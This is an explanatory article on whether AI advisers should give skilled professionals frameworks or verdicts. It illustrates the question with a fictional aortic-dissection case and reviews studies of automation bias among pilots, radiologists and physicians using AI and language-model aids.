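# Should AI Advisers Give Experts Frameworks or Verdicts?

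## What is the difference between a framework and a verdict?

A decision support system helps a person decide without deciding for them. The idea goes back at least to 1960, when the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described a "man-computer symbiosis" in which machines would extend human thinking as well as automate routine work. Early medical systems applied rules that experts wrote by hand. Later ones learn from data, and many now run on the large language models behind chatbots. Most share a design that Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, calls "recommendation-centric", in which the system gives a finished answer and the user accepts or rejects it.

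A verdict is advice that states a conclusion or recommends one course of action, with or without reasons. A framework is advice that supplies material for reasoning (facts, questions, options, evidence, criteria) and leaves the conclusion to the expert. People who design and study AI advisers disagree about which of the two a doctor, pilot or other skilled professional should get.

### One patient, seven forms of advice

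A man of 55 with high blood pressure comes to an emergency department with severe chest pain. A nurse notes that he called the pain "ripping", that it spread to his upper back, and that his pulse is weaker at the left wrist than at the right. His electrocardiogram, a trace of the heart's electrical activity, shows nothing decisive. A blood test finds slightly raised troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases. His chest X-ray looks normal. The physician, who is busy and has not read the nurse's note, suspects an acute coronary syndrome, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle, as in a heart attack.

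The patient is fictional, but doctors face the same difficulty in practice. An aortic dissection, a tear in the inner wall of the body's main artery, can look much like acute coronary syndrome. *Development and validation of identification models for aortic dissection* (Ban, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which doctors misdiagnosed 562 of 1,663 dissections, most often as that syndrome. Standard early treatment for the syndrome includes two drugs that keep blood platelets from clumping, and these can kill a patient whose aorta has torn.

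Suppose the physician turns to an AI assistant that has access to the whole record. With the same data, it could respond in any of seven ways, which run from the least conclusive to the most:

1. Relevant facts. The assistant moves the nurse's note to the top of the screen, beside the troponin result, and adds no comment.
2. Questions to ask. Did the pain reach full strength at once, or build up over some minutes? Has anyone measured blood pressure in both arms? Does the man have a known enlargement of the aorta?
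3. A list of possible diagnoses: acute coronary syndrome, aortic dissection, pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung), pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart). Doctors call such a list a differential diagnosis.
4. Evidence for and against each diagnosis on the list.
5. Criticism of the physician's own diagnosis. The physician enters "acute coronary syndrome", and the assistant replies that this leaves the weak left pulse unexplained.
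6. A recommendation with reasons: hold the antiplatelet drugs and order a CT scan of the aorta, because the type of pain and the unequal pulses suggest a dissection.
7. A bare answer: "Aortic dissection."

Setting out the evidence for and against takes the most work, and the medical literature shows what that evidence would include. The main US guideline, Gulati, Levy and colleagues' *Guideline for the Evaluation and Diagnosis of Chest Pain* (2021), treats sudden ripping pain that spreads to the back as suspicious of an aortic problem, whereas pain from the coronary arteries usually builds over a few minutes. The weak pulse also points to a dissection. *Current Understanding of Aortic Dissection* gives a missing or weakened pulse a likelihood ratio of 5.7, which means the sign is 5.7 times as common among patients with a dissection as among those without one. Equal pulses would have been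 only weak evidence against a dissection, since only about 30% of patients with one have unequal pulses.

The troponin and the X-ray count against dissection, but neither rules it out. Raised troponin suggests injury to the heart, but Ban and colleagues note that it also rises in some dissections. A torn aorta often widens the mediastinum, the space between the lungs, and this man's looks normal. However, *Chest Pain Evaluation* (Buelt, Kennady and Arnold, 2023) states that a normal mediastinum cannot rule out a dissection. Gulati and colleagues put the probability of dissection above 80% when abrupt severe pain, unequal pulses and a widened mediastinum occur together. This man's mediastinum is not widened, so that figure does not apply to him. A physician can notice this if the system lays out the evidence, but cannot tell from "Aortic dissection" alone whether the system has allowed for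 it.

### A range with two ends

Frameworks and verdicts are the two ends of this range. Recommendations and bare answers are verdicts, and the other five forms are frameworks, but the boundary isn't sharp. A list of diagnoses in order of probability comes close to an answer. So does criticism of one diagnosis when only two remain plausible. Even choosing which facts to present requires a judgement about what matters, and that judgement can be wrong. A differential diagnosis that omits aortic dissection may mislead the physician as badly as a wrong verdict.

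Researchers have divided the range in other ways. Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, distinguish systems that present information, systems that criticise a proposed decision and systems that recommend one. Tim Miller's "evaluative AI", from *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), corresponds to presenting the evidence for and against each option. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, treat an interface as a collection of "reasoning cues", discrete pieces of information that can each affect a decision, rather than assuming that a system has a single form. For the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they built eight types of cue, including unusual features of the case, what other clinicians had done, and a recommended plan. A recommendation is then one cue among several, so a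 designer can put a verdict and a framework on the same screen.

Advice varies in timing as well as form. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) separates "AI-first" workflows, in which people see the machine's recommendation before they decide, from "human-first" ones, in which they make a provisional decision first. If the physician reads "aortic dissection" on opening the record, she starts her reasoning from that diagnosis. If she has already written down "acute coronary syndrome", the same advice contradicts her and gives her a reason to go back to the patient. Most of the seven forms can come at either time, but criticism of her diagnosis can only come after she has offered one, an arrangement that researchers call critiquing.

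### What the machine takes over

A third way to describe advice is by which part of the expert's work it takes over. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Automation* (2003) defines automation as a device or system performing on its own a function that a human used to perform. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides those functions into four types: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The seven forms of advice correspond to these types roughly as follows.

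| Function | In the chest-pain case | Forms of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Finding the nurse's note, the troponin result and the X-ray | Relevant facts; questions to ask |
| Analysing it | Working out which conditions fit the findings | List of diagnoses; evidence for and against; criticism |
| Choosing an action | Settling on a scan and holding the drugs | Recommendation with reasons; bare answer |
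| Carrying it out | Booking the scan and cancelling the prescription | None, since this goes beyond advice |

Questions help with gathering information, but the machine has to analyse the case to some extent to identify what is missing. A diagnosis is strictly a result of analysis, but it belongs with choosing an action here because it largely determines the treatment, so a physician who accepts "Aortic dissection" will not give the antiplatelet drugs.

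A machine can take over each function partly or fully. For choosing an action, Parasuraman and colleagues use a ten-step scale. Near the bottom, the computer offers a full set of alternatives. One step up it narrows them to a few, and at the next it suggests one. At the top it decides and acts without regard to the human. Because the functions are separate, a designer can automate one heavily and leave another alone. For example, an assistant that searches thousands of pages of records and displays six lines gathers a lot of information but leaves the choice to the expert. A framework may therefore require as capable a machine as a verdict.

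### Following and rejecting a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite available evidence that it is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two resulting errors. In an error of commission, the clinician acts on bad advice. For example, the assistant displays "Acute coronary syndrome", and the physician prescribes the antiplatelet drugs even though she has felt the weak pulse herself. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. If the assistant gives no warning about the aorta, the physician never measures the blood pressure in the patient's other arm. Verdicts lead most directly to errors of commission, but frameworks can cause errors of omission if the expert assumes that a list or a set of questions is complete.

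Overreliance and underreliance describe what happens in a particular case. Zhang uses the usual experimental definitions, in which overreliance is accepting a wrong recommendation and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. The physician overrelies if she accepts "Acute coronary syndrome" for this patient. She underrelies if the assistant displays "Aortic dissection" and she dismisses it as another false alarm.

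These definitions are easy to apply, but they depend on whether the advice turned out to be right. Suppose an assistant is right 99 times in 100 and the physician, unaided, 85 times. Following the assistant every time is a sensible policy, yet following it in the one case where it is wrong still counts as overreliance. Zhang discusses an alternative from the computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who would ask whether the machine could be *expected* to do better than the human on that decision. This is fairer to the expert but harder to measure, and Zhang uses the usual definitions. Both versions fit verdicts better than frameworks, because an expert can accept or reject a verdict, but a set of questions contains no single answer to accept. A study of frameworks therefore has to check whether the final decision was right when the machine's material was faulty or incomplete.

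Forward reasoning runs from the facts to a decision. The physician notes the ripping pain and the unequal pulses, asks what could cause both, concludes that it is a dissection, and orders the scan. Backward reasoning starts from a proposed decision and checks it. She reads the proposed diagnosis, "Acute coronary syndrome", looks for signs that fit, finds the raised troponin and the high blood pressure, and stops there. The facts she found are true, but nothing prompted her to look for facts that do not fit.

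Zhang argues that recommendations push people into backward reasoning because they add a second task, reviewing the machine's answer, to the task of deciding. But a recommendation need not have this effect. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a study of airline pilots by Zhang and colleagues, points out that a recommendation can also confirm or challenge an option the expert already favours, and an expert who already favours an option has been reasoning forward. A late verdict may therefore do less to replace the expert's thinking than an early one.

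### Why experts are a special case

A patient who types the same symptoms into a chatbot at home can do little with a likelihood ratio. He needs to be told to call an ambulance. The case for frameworks depends on the user being able to turn such material into a decision, as an expert can.

Experts have knowledge that the machine lacks. Zhang repeats a common view that people are better at understanding context and human values, while machines can process far more data. The human advantage may come from information nobody has typed into the record, such as how the patient looks, what his wife said in the corridor, or whether the scanner is working tonight, rather than from superior medical reasoning. Expertise also changes what counts as useful advice. Sivaraman and colleagues note that highly trained users often complain that systems flag what they already know, and that conventional tools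 may help least in the complex cases where experts want support.

Experts are also accountable for their decisions. The physician signs the prescription and will have to explain it to the family, her hospital and perhaps a court. "The system recommended it" is a poor explanation if she cannot say why the recommendation was reasonable. Miller has in mind decision makers who are accountable in this way and have time to explore the options.

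Experts are often the only check on an AI adviser. If the assistant gives a wrong diagnosis to a physician working alone on a night shift, nobody else can catch the error before it affects the patient. Hospitals and regulators may count on her to catch it, but she may miss it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

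### Three things at stake

The choice between frameworks and verdicts affects decision quality, which is how good the resulting decisions are, taking into account how long they take to make. It affects oversight capacity, an expert's ability to notice and correct a machine's errors using their own judgement. It also affects epistemic autonomy, a person's control over how they form their beliefs, including their understanding of the reasons for them. Turchi and colleagues also want evaluations to cover people's skills and whether a system reduces them to "rubber-stampers", as well as accuracy.

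A form of advice can serve one of these and damage another. If a physician always follows the bare answers of the assistant that is right 99 times in 100, she will treat more patients correctly this year than she would alone. She may also get out of the habit of comparing pulses and become less likely to catch the one case in 100 that the assistant gets wrong. If the assistant gives good reasons with each answer, she has more autonomy because she can understand and endorse what she believes, but she still gets no practice in finding such reasons unaided. If it gives her only questions and evidence, she keeps the practice and the control, but she needs several minutes to reach a conclusion that the machine had at once, and for a man with a torn aorta that delay may matter more than anything else.

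## How do skilled people go wrong when a machine gives them an answer?

Automation bias includes errors of commission (acting on bad advice) and omission (missing what the machine doesn't flag). In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues studied both in aircraft cockpits, where computers had begun to plan routes and diagnose faults. Airlines and regulators had introduced this automation to reduce human error, but the psychologists suspected that it also created a new kind of error.

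### The cockpit experiments

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates on a simple flight simulator. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced these events and told them how to respond. Skitka warned this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were.

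Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction at another six. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed 2.44. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they could have caught each one by checking the gauges or the map. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

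The aid still raised the share of correct responses from about 84% to about 89%, because it helped with the 88 events that it handled properly. An aid can therefore improve people's average performance while making them much worse when it fails.

These were students, with no professional habits of checking. In 1998 Mosier and colleagues reported an experiment in which pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, where computer screens replace most of the dials, made both kinds of error too. The researchers' attempt to make some pilots more accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they *felt* accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they went back over the data, and it may mean that careful pilots both feel responsible and check more.

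### Why people follow a wrong answer

The most common explanation is that people save effort. Mosier and colleagues describe automation bias as using the machine's cues in place of "vigilant information seeking". If a machine is usually right, most checks turn up nothing, and people stop making them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, fits this explanation, since it reports that people defer more when advice is harder to verify. Skitka's experiment fits less well, because students with the aid found the task just as difficult as the others did, said they tried just as hard, and did no better with the joystick. If the aid saved them effort, they did not notice it or use it elsewhere.

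A second explanation is anchoring, in which the first answer people see pulls their own judgement towards it. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which physicians deferred more to a language model if they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. The effect was particularly strong when the suggestion came with an explanation.

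People may also reason backward from the machine's answer and look only for evidence that confirms it. Mosier's pilots sometimes "remembered" cues they would have expected to see but that never appeared. A physician who has accepted "Acute coronary syndrome" might likewise remember finding two pulses equal when she never compared them. The error is hard to investigate afterwards because the expert may sincerely report having checked.

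Finally, people may share responsibility with the machine. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). They answered this question after the flights, so some may have been explaining what they had just done. Skitka then compared 48 students who worked alone with 48 pairs. A second crew member reduced neither kind of error, perhaps because people often put in less effort when others share a task.

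The same experiment tested some remedies. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference. Telling students that they *must* verify every instruction did not reliably help. Teaching them about automation bias reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it did not reduce omissions.

Simple overconfidence in the machine does not explain these results, because students underestimated the aid's accuracy. They thought its instructions were correct about 82% of the time on average, when the actual figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones.

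Some of these explanations also fit one error better than the other. Anchoring and the search for confirmation both need an answer to start from, so they can explain why a physician acts on a wrong diagnosis but not why she misses a problem when the machine displays nothing. Omissions seem to come more from saved effort and shared responsibility, because she is relying on the machine to find problems. So a framework can still lead to omissions, even though it removes the anchor.

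Skitka's report also distinguishes two ways people make errors of commission. Some never look at the other evidence, while others see it and give it too little weight. Moving the nurse's note about the ripping pain to the top of the screen could save the patient if the physician would otherwise never read it, but a better display may not help if she reads the note and still trusts the machine's diagnosis.

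### Radiologists and the wrong category

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what they presented as an AI system. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for grading breast images. The category guides what doctors do next, but it is not a diagnosis. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

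| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost identically when the suggestions were right. Experience mattered only when the suggestions were wrong, so a hospital that tested its staff with an accurate system would not learn which of them could catch its errors. The very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, still gave the wrong category more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the radiological society that published the study, Dratsch had expected wrong suggestions to sway radiologists but was surprised that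 they affected even the highly experienced.

The least experienced readers may have had understandable reasons to defer. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that they gave the system's accuracy a median score of nine out of ten and their own skill at BI-RADS ratings two. Someone who believes the system is that much better should usually follow it. They had also just watched it get ten cases right, and nothing distinguished the 12 bad suggestions from the rest.

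The study has serious limits. It used no working AI, and the researchers chose the suggestions themselves. All the radiologists saw suggestions throughout, so the results do not show how well they would have rated the same images alone. Only five of the radiologists were very experienced.

The system was also wrong in 30% of the test cases, which is a lot for a tool in clinical use. The error rate greatly affects the total harm. If the inexperienced radiologists responded in the same way whatever the error rate, they would rate about 62% of images correctly with a system that was wrong 30% of the time, and about 78% with one that was wrong 2% of the time. But rare errors might be harder to catch, because they give people less reason to become suspicious.

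Results from real screening are more encouraging. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, and were equally good at clearing women who did not have cancer. Some radiologists may well have followed wrong AI output in individual cases, but the system's benefits outweighed any such errors.

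### Doctors with a language model

Unlike the mammography system, a language model can argue for its answer in fluent prose, and doctors usually choose whether to consult it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

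Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes these errors as subtle but detectable by a trained doctor.

Three blinded physicians scored the answers for the list of diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and those given flawed advice 73.3%; the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first group named the right leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases and the second in 76.1%. The flawed-advice group received erroneous advice in only half of its cases, so the drop in those cases was probably about twice the average. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about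 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT at all, so the effect on those who did may have been larger still.

However, every physician in the trial had access to AI advice. Part of the gap may therefore come from help that the flawed group missed, rather than from errors that the flawed advice caused. Separating the two requires a comparison with unaided doctors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites such a comparison, a simulated diagnostic study with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, and wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without any.

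*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) used a more lifelike setting. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients voiced by a language model. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases. In 140 randomly selected consultations, an assistant listened and displayed a changing list of possible diagnoses with brief reasons, along with questions to ask and examinations to consider. Most of this is a framework, but the assistant also marked some diagnoses as highly likely, which is close to a verdict.

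At the end, the physician submitted up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, these included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The physician's first choice was correct in 57.0% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations with the assistant took about 35 seconds longer, on top of an average of five and a half minutes.

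To look for overreliance, the researchers also ran the assistant during the unaided consultations without showing physicians its output. Its leading suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations. In those cases, the physicians' first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion 55.8% of the time when they could see it and 38.8% of the time when they could not.

Judging by this control, most of the matching errors probably came from the cases themselves, which misled doctors and the model in the same way. The remaining 17 points are a sign of overreliance, but the trial was too small to confirm it. The plausible range ran from slightly fewer matching errors with the assistant to 37 points more.

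Assisted physicians did 44 points better than unaided physicians in the hardest quarter of cases and about eight points worse in the easiest quarter. These figures probably exaggerate the contrast, because Cusacovich and colleagues measured difficulty by how often unaided physicians failed in the same trial. A case that those physicians got right by luck therefore counted as easy and left the assisted group little room to do better.

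There are other reasons to be cautious about the gains. The unaided physicians could not look anything up, although they could in a real clinic, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. The assistant ran on GPT-4o models in the spring of 2025. A current model would probably be wrong less often, but that is little evidence of whether a doctor would notice its errors.

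### A trial that found no change in doctors' notes

The best counter-evidence comes from ordinary hospital work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a chatbot called PreA with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. About two thirds of the patients talked to PreA on a phone before seeing the specialist. It asked about their history and symptoms, then wrote a report with one to three possible diagnoses, evidence for and against each, and suggested tests and treatments. The specialist spent an average of 15 seconds reading the report just before the patient came in.

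If the specialists had copied the conclusions of the chatbot, PreA, their notes on patients who used it should have differed from their notes on other patients. The researchers trained a program to tell the two sets apart, using 876 notes, and it did no better than chance. They also compared history-taking, physical examinations, diagnoses, tests and treatments separately and found no significant differences. But consultations with patients who used PreA on their own were 29% shorter, and about two thirds of the specialists called the chatbot useful for their decisions.

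Several features of the trial could explain why no bias appeared. The researchers let specialists see the report only on the patient's phone, to prevent copying. The report gave evidence for and against each diagnosis, which the researchers hoped would reduce anchoring. The specialists then met the patient and could ask their own questions.

But Tao and colleagues planted no errors. In a later comparison, the chatbot's diagnoses agreed with the specialist's in two thirds of cases and conflicted in only a few per cent; the remaining notes were blank. When the two agree this often, a doctor who follows the chatbot writes much the same thing as one who ignores it. The trial is good evidence that PreA did not change specialists' decisions wholesale, but it cannot show what they would have done with a plausible wrong diagnosis, the situation Qazi and Dratsch created.

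Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. This seems right about the size of the effect in practice. There is stronger evidence that skilled people often follow wrong advice they are given, since the same result appears in pilots, radiologists and general physicians.

### How far expertise protects

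Expertise only partly protects people from errors of commission. In the mammography study, very experienced readers were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to give the right category when the AI suggested a wrong one. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a similar pattern in a newer study, in which researchers manipulated the AI's output. Even with heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the system, senior radiologists made a biased decision in about one in six of the manipulated cases, and junior ones in one in five.

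There is less reason to think that experience prevents omissions. In a later cockpit study from Mosier's group, more experienced pilots were more likely to miss problems the automation had failed to flag, perhaps because they had come to expect an alert after years of reliable automation.

Knowing about AI seems to protect people from a machine's errors less than knowing the subject does. Qazi's physicians had spent 20 hours learning about language models and still accepted errors they were supposed to be able to spot. A short lesson on automation bias helped Skitka's students, but they still followed more than two of the six wrong instructions. Reminding people of their responsibility has also worked poorly. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that telling people they were responsible for a final hiring decision did not reduce their bias, much as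 added accountability had not changed the pilots' performance.

Experts also have less to gain from a machine. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. In the Spanish trial, the physicians who did worst unaided gained the most from the assistant, and the best had no measurable gain. This comparison has the same statistical weakness as the one between easy and hard cases.

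Some experts make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. Medical Economics, an American trade magazine, reports that people tend to override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts such as physicians. A confident specialist may therefore resist a wrong verdict for the same reason she resists a right one. Her resistance is most useful when it is based on evidence from the case, such as a weak left pulse she has felt herself, because that gives her a way to tell whether the verdict is right.

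## What happened when pilots got information instead of recommendations?

If having their own evidence helps experts resist a wrong verdict, a machine might do better to give them evidence and let them draw the conclusion. Researchers can test this on pilots because a flight simulator lets them present the same storm or engine failure to everyone and vary only the computer's help. In three such studies, published between 1994 and 2024, some pilots got help that came closer to a verdict than the help others got, and the computer was sometimes wrong in each study.

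### Routes around a storm

Airliners rarely follow their original flight plans exactly. When a storm blocks the route, the crew must choose another, usually from a great many options. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave this task to 30 airline pilots with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying.

The researchers built three versions of a planning tool and randomly assigned ten pilots to each. Every version included a map with the current weather and a forecast for one hour ahead. In the first version, pilots sketched a route by clicking on navigational fixes, the named points that aircraft fly between, and the computer worked out the altitudes, fuel and arrival time but never proposed a route. In the second version, pilots could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest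 route within them. The third version kept these tools, but when the computer detected a problem with the original route, it also displayed, without being asked, an alternative that should avoid all turbulence and rain.

The sketching version is a framework because it gives pilots facts and feedback on their own ideas. The automatic version starts with a verdict, although pilots could examine it with the same tools. Each pilot worked through the same four cases.

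| Case | Quality of the computer's route | Sketching only | Suggestion on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | Reasonable | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | Best available | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | Poor | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | A matter of preference | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

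The table shows how many pilots chose the computer's route or a very similar one. Pilots who could only sketch had to find that route themselves.

In the first case, all 30 pilots went north around a line of thunderstorms. Most pilots who could get a suggestion from the computer took its route, which passed fairly close to the storms, while six of the ten sketchers stayed further away. Four sketchers also worked out a southern route in detail for comparison, which none of the other 20 pilots did. Every pilot's choice was reasonable, so the extra caution made no difference to safety here.

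In the second case, pilots did worse without suggestions. The storm looked smaller to the south, but the northern route was better, mainly because it had tailwinds instead of headwinds. Four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Seven of those ten opened the wind display, compared with only three of the ten pilots who could request a route. Yet nine of the pilots who could request a route went north, because the computer found that route for them.

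Layton and colleagues chose the third case because the computer handled it badly. Thunderstorms were scattered across the region, some too tall to fly over. The computer automatically suggested an eastern route between two severe storms. It treated the forecast as certain, but summer storms in Texas are volatile, and these two could have grown and merged. One pilot who sketched routes without computer suggestions chose the eastern route, compared with three who could request suggestions and four who received one automatically.

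*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues on the same experiment, states that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor route. The counts were four pilots out of ten and one out of ten. Even if the designs had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 30% of the time. What the pilots said and did as they planned is better evidence than these totals.

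The fourth case was a single storm near Dallas. Going north saved about 2% of the fuel and three minutes, but the storm was drifting that way. Some pilots thought the saving worthwhile and others preferred the safer margin. Nobody could show that either preference was correct, so Layton and colleagues conclude that a tool should let pilots explore their own routes even if it also makes suggestions.

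### Why sketching made pilots doubt the forecast

A pilot who sketches a route builds it one leg at a time. In the first case, once a sketcher's route had passed north of the storm, he had to choose a next fix that would either take him further east or turn him south towards his destination straight away. He zoomed in to decide and could see that the shorter leg ran close to the forecast storm. Pilots then began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One said, "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go."

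Pilots who received a suggested route usually viewed it on a map of the whole country. At that scale the route appeared to clear the storm, and its fuel and time looked good, so they accepted it. They had access to the same forecast as the pilots who sketched their own routes, but their task didn't require them to examine the leg near the storm.

Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow a label. It leaves out the fact that the pilots never looked closely at the risky leg. A designer who knows this can change the display so that pilots examine that leg. Without that detail, the designer might just add a warning or tell pilots to be more sceptical.

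The label also fits the third case badly, because the pilots who received the automatic suggestion did not accept it blindly. Although they chose the poor route most often, nine of the ten worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the sketchers and three of the pilots who could request suggestions.

Their comments help explain this. Several of them came up with a western alternative but rejected it only because it had moderate turbulence in the last third of the flight. They could think of no other plausible route, so they went back to the computer's. They had examined the western route strictly, but had not asked what would happen on the computer's eastern route if the storms grew. One of these pilots said afterwards that he preferred the western route. The computer's early suggestion had become the default, which a pilot would fly unless he found something better.

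Sketching did not prevent bad decisions either. The one sketcher who chose the eastern route worked from fix to fix, avoiding whichever storm was nearest, and never compared the whole route with a western one. Another went all the way around the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than he would have on the more reasonable western route. Two others each made six attempts before settling on a route. In a real cockpit, those attempts would take time and attention away from flying.

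For this reason, Layton and colleagues reject the simple rule that designers should automate less to keep people involved. They suggest that the computer could find the best route on each side of a storm and let the pilot choose between them. This would still be a framework, but it would spare pilots the search that sketchers found difficult. Having to choose might also make pilots look at the weather more carefully. The researchers did not test this design, and they warn that pilots might fixate on the listed routes and miss a better one.

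The pilots liked the tool, and one praised it by saying, "It's like delegating responsibility." This is slightly worrying because the students in Skitka's cockpit experiment who felt able to off-load responsibility made more errors.

Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, extended the comparison to 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground. A "brittle" system fails in situations its designers did not anticipate, and the usual safeguard is to have a person make the final decision. The researchers found that a recommendation can weaken this safeguard if it comes early in the person's thinking, because it affects how they assess the situation as well as how they compare the options. The paper also covers 30 pilots, but they are probably the same ones as before, so the dispatchers are the new evidence.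 Since dispatchers plan routes for a living, the effect probably isn't just due to pilots having less practice at it.

### Ice on the wings or the tail

Layton's pilots could take their time, but a pilot whose aircraft is icing up may have to act within seconds. Ice can make the wings or the tailplane stall, which means they no longer produce enough lift. Pilots normally recover from a wing stall by lowering the nose and from a tailplane stall by raising it. A pilot who confuses the two may make the stall worse.

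Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared two ways of helping with this problem. They divided 27 commercial pilots into three groups of nine, and each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator. Ice formed on the wings in eight approaches and on the tailplane in another eight. One group had no aid. The second had a "status" display, which showed where the ice was, and the third had a "command" display, which showed what to do about it. The information was correct 70% of the time.

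Pilots with either display handled the ice better than unaided pilots when the information was accurate, and worse when it was wrong. Wrong information did more harm on the command display than on the status display, and was particularly harmful when the icing condition was unfamiliar.

Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) give some of the stall rates in a progress report on the wider project that included this study. Pilots stalled 30% of the time without aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. Bragg and colleagues do not say which display these figures describe, so the figures show the effect of accuracy but not of the form of advice.

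At these rates, pilots with an aid that was right 70% of the time would stall about 39% of the time overall, more often than pilots with no aid. Assuming pilots reacted to the aid the same way whatever its accuracy, it would have to be right about 83% of the time for them to stall no more often than pilots without one. A highly accurate aid could therefore be worth having in either form, though its rare errors would still be dangerous.

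The status display did some harm even though it left the choice of action to pilots, who have few ways to check a report about ice. In the same project's survey of regional airline pilots, 93% of the 386 respondents said they mainly detect ice by looking for it. They cannot always see every surface, especially the tailplane. The simulator reproduced the shaking that ice causes, but pilots still had to interpret it under time pressure.

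The status display also gave a conclusion, since "Ice on the tailplane" is a diagnosis. It is closer to "Aortic dissection" than to the nurse's note about ripping pain. Sarter and Schroeder were therefore comparing a verdict about the situation with a verdict about what to do. Their results cannot show how pilots would have done with only the underlying evidence, such as changes in airspeed and handling.

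Wrong commands hurt more than wrong diagnoses because they gave pilots one fewer chance to catch the mistake. As Bragg and colleagues explain, a command saves the crew from having to work out what to do from a diagnosis. That helps in an emergency, but a pilot who works it out herself may notice that something doesn't fit.

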